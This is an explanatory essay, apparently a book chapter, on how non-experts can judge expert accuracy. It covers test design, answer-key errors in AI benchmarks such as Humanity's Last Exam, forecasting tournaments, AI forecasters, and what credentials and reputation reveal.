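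This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about cultures from one contaminated incubator provide little more information than one question would. Calleo looked at three studies in which experts estimated similar quantities for several regions and periods, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each region in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would have made many answers wrong together. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in these studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figure depends on how one models the connections between questions.

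Adding more questions of the same kind can make the test worse, because the score becomes stricter as the number of questions grows, even if the new questions add little evidence. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on calibration about 25% of the time with 20 questions and 68% of the time with 100. With independent questions, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The manager should therefore draw questions from different laboratories, cell types and causes of death.

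### Why the best scorer is probably not that good

Suppose 50 candidates who are each right 80% of the time take a 20-question test. There is a 44% chance that at least one will get every question right. The top scorer in a large group has usually been lucky as well as skilled, and will probably do worse at work than on the test.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score toward what the organizer expected before the test. Suppose earlier candidates were right 70% of the time on average, and the organizer gives this expectation the same weight as 20 questions. If a new candidate gets 18 out of 20, the organizer adds 20 imaginary questions, 14 of them answered correctly. The estimate is then (14 + 18) / (20 + 20), or 80%, instead of the raw 90%. A candidate who gets 90 out of 100 has the same raw score but a higher estimate of (14 + 90) / (20 + 100), or 87%, because a longer test gives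 more reason to believe the score.

How much weight to give the expected accuracy depends on how much candidates' true accuracy varies. Counting it as twenty questions is about right if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and it should count for more if candidates are more alike. Shrinking scores toward the expected accuracy doesn't change the ranking when everyone takes a test of the same length, but it can when the lengths differ. If the expected accuracy is 70% and counts as twenty questions, a candidate who gets 10 out of 10 has an estimated accuracy of 80%, while one who gets 88 out of 100 has an estimate of 85% and is the better choice.

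### Leaked questions

Once the answers to a test leak, its scores reflect who has seen them. One sign of a leak is that each new group of candidates scores higher on old questions but no better on new ones. Another is that a candidate's answers match the answer key on questions where the key later turns out to be wrong. An honest candidate could make the same mistake once or twice, but is unlikely to do so repeatedly.

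*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two precautions in Humanity's Last Exam that would also work in tests of people. The organizers kept a private set of questions, so that developers could not raise a model's score on it by training the model on the public ones. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, checked these by hand, and removed the ones that were easy to look up. An employer can likewise run a test through current AI models before using it. If candidates working at home make the same unusual mistakes as one of the models, they may have copied from it.

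### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam also shows how hard it is to get the answers right. The audits of its biology and chemistry answers produced different results partly because they required different numbers of objections to count an answer as faulty. On the health-focused questions, several reviewers judged 18% of the answers faulty after discussion, but the figure rose to 25% if one reviewer's objection was enough. The organizers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers across all subjects.

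Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain.

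Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of test questions, then retested leading models on them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. AI models helped find and correct the errors, which may have biased some corrections toward the answers that models tend to give. Even so, errors in the test caused much of the models' apparent failure.

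Errors in the answer key can also make human candidates harder to tell apart. Suppose graders have to mark a model's answers as correct or wrong, and 18% of the answer key is wrong. A grader who is right 90% of the time would score about 76%, and one who is right 70% of the time would score about 63%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 100 questions instead of 30.

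When an answer key is wrong, strong candidates often miss the question. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers gave statistics exams to AI models and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. They checked these questions against the original exam materials and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. Most of the other flagged questions were difficult or depended on an image. A question that strong candidates miss is therefore worth rechecking, but their answers alone don't justify changing the key. The key may also be wrong when candidates agree with it, since they may all share the same mistake.

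The person who objects to an answer may also be wrong. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes several cases in which one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The manager should send disputed questions to more than one person and drop those that stay in dispute.

Mistakes in the questions and answers are easier to fix before the test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors had to write out a full solution to every question they submitted, even though neither the AI models taking the test nor the judges would see it. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the answer, which was then corrected. Contributors then read one another's questions and found more errors. A novice can require both steps without understanding any of the solutions.

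### Tests that are easier than the job

Questions with known answers are likely to be easier than real work, because someone was able to settle them. Dropping disputed questions widens this difference in difficulty. A test built this way would leave out the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues could not settle, though a specialist may face similar questions every week.

If nearly everyone scores above 95%, the test is probably too easy to tell candidates apart. Even a test that separates candidates well can be easier than the job, and the organizer will only discover this by measuring accuracy at work. One way is to take a random sample of finished work each month, pay a separate group to work out the correct answers thoroughly, and compare the experts' accuracy on the sample with their test scores. The sample has to be random because a sample of items that were easy to settle would, like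 the test, be easier than the job as a whole.

### Work samples and interviews

Personnel psychologists call a test made of real tasks a work sample. For decades, they have compared work samples with interviews by measuring each method's validity, the correlation between candidates' results and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the results don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

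Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered many of the accepted figures. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired, who are usually more alike than the people who applied, and this makes the observed correlation smaller. Researchers had been correcting for the effect, but Sackett and colleagues found that the corrections were often too large. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* sets the new figures beside those from a well-known 1998 review:

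| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Work samples fell from first place in this group to third, behind structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. A candidate in the top half on a structured interview (validity 0.42) has about a 64% chance of being in the top half on the job, only slightly more than the chance of about 61% for a candidate in the top half on a work sample (validity 0.33).

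The last column shows how much validity varies from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues stress this variation in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. At one standard deviation below the average, an interview has a validity of 0.23 and a work sample 0.24. An employer who doesn't know whether its interviews are better or worse than average therefore has little reason to prefer them to work samples.

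*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) adds that interviews and work samples are methods that can each measure almost any skill. An interview about teamwork and a work sample of typing therefore differ in the skill they measure as well as the method. These studies also usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which may reflect punctuality and cooperation as much as accuracy, whereas a company that wants correct grades cares mostly about accuracy.

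The manager also has reason to prefer the work sample because anyone can score it against a reliable key, while scoring a biologist's interview answers about cell death requires knowing what a good answer would be. A structured interview is more useful for things the manager can judge, such as whether a candidate can describe a time they turned down work because it was outside their specialty.

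## What forecasting tournaments show about track records

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions about future events, and the organizers score their answers once the outcomes are known. Nobody can leak the answers, because they don't exist yet, and large tournaments include hundreds of questions. This makes tournaments a good way to test how well a novice can predict someone's future accuracy from a strong track record.

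### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a competition to find accurate ways of forecasting world events. Each competing research group ran its own tournament on the same questions (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021). One group was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. A researcher from the project told the World Economic Forum (2015) that the project recruited thousands of forecasters from blogs, professional societies and research centers. The forecasters received new questions every two weeks and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

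The competition included 481 questions over four seasons, which generally lasted about nine months. A typical question stayed open for about three months. The project calculated a daily Brier score for each forecaster's current answer, then averaged the scores. Someone who skipped a question received the median score of their peers, so avoiding hard questions brought no advantage. After each season, the project invited the most accurate 2% of forecasters to work as "superforecasters."

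The researchers also found three ways to make people more accurate: an hour of training in probability, working in teams, and "tracking", which meant putting the best forecasters together in teams. Superforecasters therefore had help from other superforecasters, so their later results don't measure individual skill alone.

### How stable the rankings were

A forecaster's high rank is useful to a novice only if the forecaster keeps it. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that, among 515 people who forecast alone, accuracy on a random half of each person's questions had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other half. It also reports that leaderboard ranks were less stable from one season to the next, with correlations of 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth.

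With a correlation of 0.74, someone in the top half on one set of questions has about a 77% chance of being in the top half on the other. Between seasons, the correlations imply a chance of only 62 to 65%, about the same as for structured interviews. One likely reason is that the two random halves of the questions come from the same months, when a person's effort and interests change little. A manager should therefore give less weight to an old record than to a recent one of the same length.

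How well a track record predicts future results also depends on how the tournament keeps score. Some of the project's forecasters traded bets on the outcomes in prediction markets, and the project ranked them by earnings. Those ranks correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18 from one season to the next, so earnings predicted future results less well than Brier scores did.

Himmelstein and colleagues studied a 2018 follow-up tournament with 188 questions, such as whether the World Health Organization would declare an international health emergency before September 1. Among 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts, accuracy on the first 94 questions to be settled correlated at 0.36 with accuracy on the rest. The average volunteer answered only about 14 questions, so luck strongly affected many scores.

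Timing also affected the scores, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Someone who answers a week before an election will usually look better than someone who answered three months before. When Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.40. An employer can avoid the problem by having all candidates answer on the same day.

### Predicting accuracy without a record

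New candidates have no record, which Himmelstein and colleagues call the "cold start" problem. Researchers have looked for traits and habits that could substitute for one. The correlations below come from Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of the Good Judgment data. A positive number means people with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
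| Closeness to the group's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Scores on reasoning and number tests | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts (near 0 or 1) | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness, by questionnaire | −0.13 |
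| Number of questions answered | −0.25 |

People's behavior predicted their accuracy much better than their descriptions of themselves did. Scores on a questionnaire about open-mindedness predicted accuracy poorly, but people who often changed their forecasts by small amounts tended to be accurate. These are only correlations, and an employer who rewarded frequent revision would get many pointless revisions. It would be safer to record how candidates revise their answers without telling them that it counts.

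Tetlock's earlier study of political experts used a questionnaire to divide them into "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Among the Good Judgment forecasters, however, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the measure may still work for specialists, but warn that a well-known questionnaire becomes less useful as people learn which answers look good.

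People who answered more questions were less accurate (last row of the table), which is a warning for companies that pay by the item. An earlier study of the same project found that people who deliberated longer were more accurate (a correlation of 0.30). Those who answered the most questions may have given each one too little thought, though the data can't show this.

In the 2018 tournament, test scores, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. These traits were useful when little else was available, but Himmelstein and colleagues found that past accuracy became the better predictor as more questions were settled. Atanasov and Himmelstein got a similar result from a statistical model that drops any measure that adds too little to its predictions. Once the model included forecasters'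 accuracy on half the questions, it dropped the intelligence tests, political knowledge, degrees and self-ratings, but kept some information about how people forecast.

### A one-hour test of forecasting

The Good Judgment Project needed months to find its best forecasters. The 2025 version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes a candidate one hour and combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Candidates answer each forecasting question with five estimates of a future quantity, from low to high, much like the three percentiles in Cooke's method (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). The organizer still can't score the forecasts until the events have happened.

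According to its developers, the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so if an employer guessed that every candidate was average, the typical error would equal the standard deviation of accuracy. Using the test would cut the average squared error by 75%, which would halve the typical error. The 75% does not mean that people who pass are right 75% of the time. The correlation between test scores and accuracy is √0.75, or about 0.87, and someone in the top half on the test would have about an 83% chance of being in the top half for accuracy.

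The 0.87 correlation is higher than the 0.74 correlation between two halves of Good Judgment forecasters' records. It may be higher because the test's developers measured accuracy more precisely or tested people whose skill varied more widely. An employer choosing among biologists who all reason well should expect a lower correlation.

The top 20% of people who took the test were about as accurate as superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, so a company that considered only the top quarter would have turned them away even though they had already proved themselves in long tournaments.

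Sensitivity to base rates (giving proper weight to how common something is) and Bayesian reasoning (changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives) both predicted accuracy, even after the researchers took general intelligence into account. Both abilities would be useful to the manager's biologists, since contamination might be a far more common cause of dead cells than the protein in a model's explanation.

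Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, examined how well reasoning tasks alone could predict forecasting skill, without waiting for the outcomes of forecast events. They gave the tasks to 170 people and later to another 1,194, who also made forecasts. In the larger group, task scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy, accounting for about 45% of the variance in accuracy.

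The full set of tasks took about 103 minutes, so Merkle and colleagues also designed an adaptive version, in which a person's results so far determine the next task. They tested it on data from the smaller group. The first task measured denominator neglect, the mistake of treating 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10. It took two or three minutes, and scores on it already correlated above 0.5 with accuracy. The correlation reached 0.60 after about half an hour and 0.67 after an hour, and more testing added almost nothing. After half an hour of testing, someone in the top half on the tasks would have about a 70% chance of being in the top half for accuracy, compared with about 73% after an hour.

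These correlations are far higher than the 0.27 for reasoning tests in the Good Judgment data. All the forecasting questions in the study by Merkle and colleagues asked for the future value of something people could track over time, which is close to what tests of number patterns measure. Judging why a cell culture died is a different kind of task, so the manager shouldn't assume the tests would predict skill at it equally well. The researchers also learned more from the tests about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so the tests are better for ruling people out than for picking the best.

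### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Supervising AI sometimes means judging dangers decades away, and nobody has a track record on those. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether skill at short-range questions was linked to opinions about long-range ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

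By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

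The two groups differed more on AI. Participants forecast AI's results on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On all four questions, AI did better than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
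|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The four questions are not independent, though, because faster AI progress than expected would make all four forecasts wrong together.

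On climate technology, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both climate technology and AI. This made their AI forecasts more accurate, so their better results on AI don't necessarily show that knowing the field helped them.

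Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. A manager who tests candidates should also score a simple rule on the same questions, because the company has little reason to pay a candidate who can't beat the rule.

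### How far a record can be stretched

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range opinions to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. If a government wanted advice on catastrophic risk from AI and kept only the participants with the best short-range scores, it would be left with about the same range of opinions.

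Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about 2100, but nobody yet knows which of those estimates are right, so short-range skill could still be useful for long-range questions. Noise may also have hidden some of the correlation between accuracy and long-range views, because 38 questions is a small sample and the participants were close in skill. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

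When researchers have compared experts' accuracy on different kinds of questions, they have found that some skill carries over. In Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on longer-term ones, and calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. A good record in a neighboring area is therefore some evidence of reliability, but these figures come from political forecasting and give a novice little evidence about how well experts predict events a lifetime away.

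Track records are especially weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose two safety evaluators assess 20 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure. The first correctly says 2% every time, and the second always says 0%. There is a 67% chance that none of the systems fails. If none does, the second evaluator gets a perfect score and beats the first. To test whether an evaluator can recognize danger, a developer needs to include some systems that have already failed, without saying which ones.

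### When everyone follows the early leaders

Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer model in which using records too early makes a whole community less accurate. In the model, simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round they toss the coin and update their beliefs, some more carefully than others. They also predict the next toss, and everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score for those predictions. Each scientist then moves partway toward the average belief of the scientists with the best records.

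Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists saw the records but did not share their beliefs. Listening to the top performers made the group less accurate on average. It also weakened the link between the group's trust in a scientist and that scientist's accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records through luck, and their mistakes spread because the others listened to them.

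Longer records didn't solve the problem, because by then most scientists believed nearly the same thing. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists whose estimates are 70% and 72%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.02², or 0.0004. Even if both predicted the same tosses, they would need to predict about 8,400 of them for the gap between their scores to reach two standard errors.

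It worked best to have the scientists ignore one another for the first 50 tosses. The group then became much more accurate once they started to listen. Having half of them choose whom to listen to at random also helped, but less, because those scientists sometimes listened to people with poor records.

The scientists in Huang's model all gather their own evidence, so none of them is a complete novice, but the model matters to novices because they often rely on whoever the experts admire. Other models are more hopeful, including one in which people learn slowly whom to trust and see only the results of the people they consult. An AI company can avoid the worst case by keeping its labelers' answers private until each labeler has a long record. If it published a leaderboard after 20 questions and let everyone read the leaders' answers, it would soon be unable to tell who was good.

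### AI forecasters

A novice who needs short-range forecasts can now consider AI systems as well as people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the summer lead about 94% of the time.

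The best individual people were still slightly ahead, with four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so anyone who relies on AI forecasts still has to choose among systems. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, open to people and bots, in August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places.

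The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result from its ForecastBench test in July 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it says that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with an old human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because its professionals answer the same current questions as the bots.

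Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August 2026. An entrant could therefore build a good record on these questions just by repeating the price, which makes it hard to tell judgment from copying. A manager who shows candidates a model's answer before asking for theirs would have the same problem.

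AI systems can also have access to the answers in advance. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions that had already been settled. The outcomes can leak into such tests, for example through a model's training data or its web searches.

Even an accurate track record for an AI system may go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their systems. Cassi AI, whose system led ForecastBench in July, had changed how it gathered and organized information since January. A manager who chose the system based on its January results would have got a somewhat different forecaster. This would also happen if a manager chose a person who had built a record with an AI system's help and then had to work without it or check its answers.

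## Credentials, experience and reputation

Tests and track records take time to build, so most employers start with a candidate's CV, which lists degrees, years of work, publications and job titles. They can also learn what colleagues think of the candidate with a few phone calls. The manager with the dead cell culture could collect all this in an afternoon without learning any biology.

### What a credential certifies

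A degree or license certifies that its holder once met a standard set by people who knew the field. A novice who trusts the credential is trusting the judgment of those people, who act as meta-experts. The credential usually covers a whole subject rather than the particular task, and it may be decades old.

Most credentials are also pass-or-fail, so they do not show which holders are more skilled. Suppose skill in a field follows a bell curve, and only the most skilled tenth of people earn a certificate. On average, holders would be about two standard deviations more skilled than everyone else, but skill would still vary among them, with a standard deviation about 40% as large as in the whole population. Real exams measure skill imperfectly, which makes the gap between holders and everyone else smaller and the variation among holders larger.

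Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households' predictions were far less accurate. Vivalt and DellaVigna (2026), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts about 100 social science research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's field did not make forecasters more accurate.

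*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared academic experts' and non-experts' forecasts of how people would perform a task under 15 different incentives. As a group, the experts predicted performance under each incentive more accurately, but they were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Among the experts, accuracy didn't correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience with the setting.

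Degrees are a better guide for questions that require specific knowledge, such as those on the science test GPQA, than for questions about a wide range of world events, such as those in the Good Judgment Project.

### How well reputation predicts accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the experts whom others respect most are also the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications. They briefly described their training and work to one another, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about the workshop's topic.

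The questions had numerical answers, which the organizers took from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. Participants gave a best guess and a range, discussed the group's answers, and then answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth, using a scale that prevented one wild guess from dominating the score.

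Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with average peer ratings, and the two matched closely even in workshops where most participants didn't know one another. In all six workshops, people with more years of experience tended to get higher peer ratings, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. If the manager asks a biologist and the biologist's colleagues how good the biologist is, they may all be judging by the same CV, so their agreement adds little evidence.

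Reputation was much less closely related to accuracy. The table shows the correlation between peer ratings and error, so a negative number means better-regarded people were more accurate.

| Workshop topic | People compared | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
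| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the accurate people in a group and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

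The workshops were too small to show that reputation is useless, though. With 25 people, a correlation has to be about 0.4 in either direction to reach significance, so a workshop of that size would miss a true correlation of −0.3 about 70% of the time. A test of 5 to 10 questions also measures each person's accuracy poorly, which pulls the correlations toward zero.

Nine of the 12 correlations are negative. Weighted by the number of people, they average about −0.18 both before and after discussion. If that is the true figure, someone in the top half of a group by reputation has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. A manager could reasonably use reputation to break a tie, but should give it much less weight than a good test.

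### Titles, publications and seniority

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) later tested more people on the same questions. The 76 participants predicted measurements that monitoring programs would soon make on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions. Performance did not clearly differ by title, age or employer, or by whether anyone had previously asked the person for expert advice about the reef. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge didn't predict accuracy either.

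People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had published nothing. Their ranges contained the true value about 15 percentage points more often. Publishing more than once made no further difference, as one would expect if publication worked like a pass-or-fail credential. However, the researchers compared so many characteristics that the 15-point difference could have arisen by chance.

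Hemming and colleagues also asked participants to recommend experts. They named 85 men and 37 women, which may simply reflect how many men and women work in the field. The women who took part were slightly more accurate than the men and much better calibrated. Women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, partly because women gave wider ranges. An organizer who relied only on peer recommendations would have missed the most accurate and best-calibrated participants.

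Cancer research is closer to the manager's problem. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast what would happen when other laboratories repeated published experiments on mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with known results did. The researchers' average Brier score across all forecasts, including those about the size of the effects, was 0.40, worse than if they had always answered 50%.

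Researchers with a higher h-index were somewhat more accurate. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Specialists did slightly worse on studies close to their own research than researchers whose work was less related. On the question about statistical significance, specialists scored 0.61 and the others scored 0.52, where lower is better. More confident people also tended to be less accurate.

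These differences are hard to interpret because all five repeats failed, so more pessimistic people scored better whether or not they were better judges. Prominent researchers may be more doubtful about published results, and specialists more hopeful about work like their own. The manager therefore shouldn't conclude from this study that specialists are a bad choice.

Seniority has also been a poor guide to doctors' accuracy. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) analyzed diagnoses by British general practitioners. In one data set, 260 doctors diagnosed nine written cases, and in the other, 30 doctors diagnosed 12 patients played by actors. Years of experience did not reliably predict accuracy in either data set, and the weak trend in both favored the less experienced doctors.

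Blanchard and colleagues simulated groups of three to nine doctors and found that following the most senior member generally gave worse results than relying on an average doctor. Following the most confident member helped a little with written cases, but not with actors playing patients. A patient who gets conflicting opinions from two general practitioners therefore has no good reason to side with the more senior one, and only a weak reason to side with the one who sounds more confident.

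### Where experience helps

Burgman and colleagues cite weather forecasting and physics as fields where people's judgments improve with experience, because they get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. A general practitioner, by contrast, may never hear about a wrong diagnosis if the patient recovers anyway or goes to another doctor.

Experience also seems to help people grade medicinal herbs. In *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 13 experts judged the quality of 11 batches of a dried fruit used in Chinese medicine. They graded every batch twice, in a different order each time. Experts with longer careers were more likely to give a batch the same grade both times, while education and type of workplace made no difference. This is weak evidence that experience improves accuracy, because the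 study was small and an experienced grader could repeat the same mistake.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the experts' grades depended mainly on the fruit's color and size. They put both on a reference card and gave it to 13 inexperienced students, who agreed with one another over 80% of the time, more than the experts had. If a task depends on a few visible signs, a company may be able to write them down for novices instead of hiring people with decades of experience.

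When a candidate has "20 years in biology", the manager should ask how many of those years they spent on the task in question and how they found out when they were wrong. Three years spent diagnosing failed cultures, with a laboratory test to confirm each diagnosis, may be worth more than 20 years of running a department.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

A non-expert manager trusts a doctorate because a university awarded it. An accrediting body may have approved the university, but the manager can't judge that body's competence any better than the university's. Consulting a meta-expert, someone who evaluates experts, leads to the same regress, since the manager would have to know which meta-experts to trust.

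Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is optimistic that ordinary people can judge experts anyway. The paper offers criteria that anyone with a high school education and access to the web should be able to apply. The first is a ranking of expertise in eight steps:

1. People with no scientific training
2. People with a science degree or a professional degree in a distant applied field
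3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. Scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking the statistics
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. Scientists who regularly publish research in the field
7. Scientists whose current work other experts recognize and build on
8. Leaders of the field, such as winners of major prizes

Anderson recommends giving people more weight the higher they are in this ranking, with the weight rising especially steeply over the last three steps. A novice should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading quotations. Refusing to share data, avoiding peer review and ignoring refutations also count against an expert, because they show that the expert is unwilling to answer to other researchers. Finally, the novice should check whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson applied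 these criteria to climate change and found the necessary information on Wikipedia, through the first results of a simple web search.

The evidence on accuracy supports the lower part of this ranking better than the top. Trained people are often more accurate than lay people, and the reef study gives some support to preferring people who have published. But citations, academic rank and seniority, which matter most at the top of the ranking, mostly failed to predict which experts would be more accurate. However, Anderson had a different purpose. A citizen deciding whether to believe in climate change needs to know what the field has established. Leading researchers are likely to know that, even if they are no better than their colleagues at estimating an unknown number.

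The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that novices can use such criteria to settle real disputes. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) argues that applying each criterion properly takes expertise in the field. Long-running disputes often have people with excellent credentials on both sides. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of campaigners who cast doubt on mainstream science. Dissenters can explain a low citation count by saying that the establishment shuts them out, and a novice would have to know the field well to tell whether this is true.

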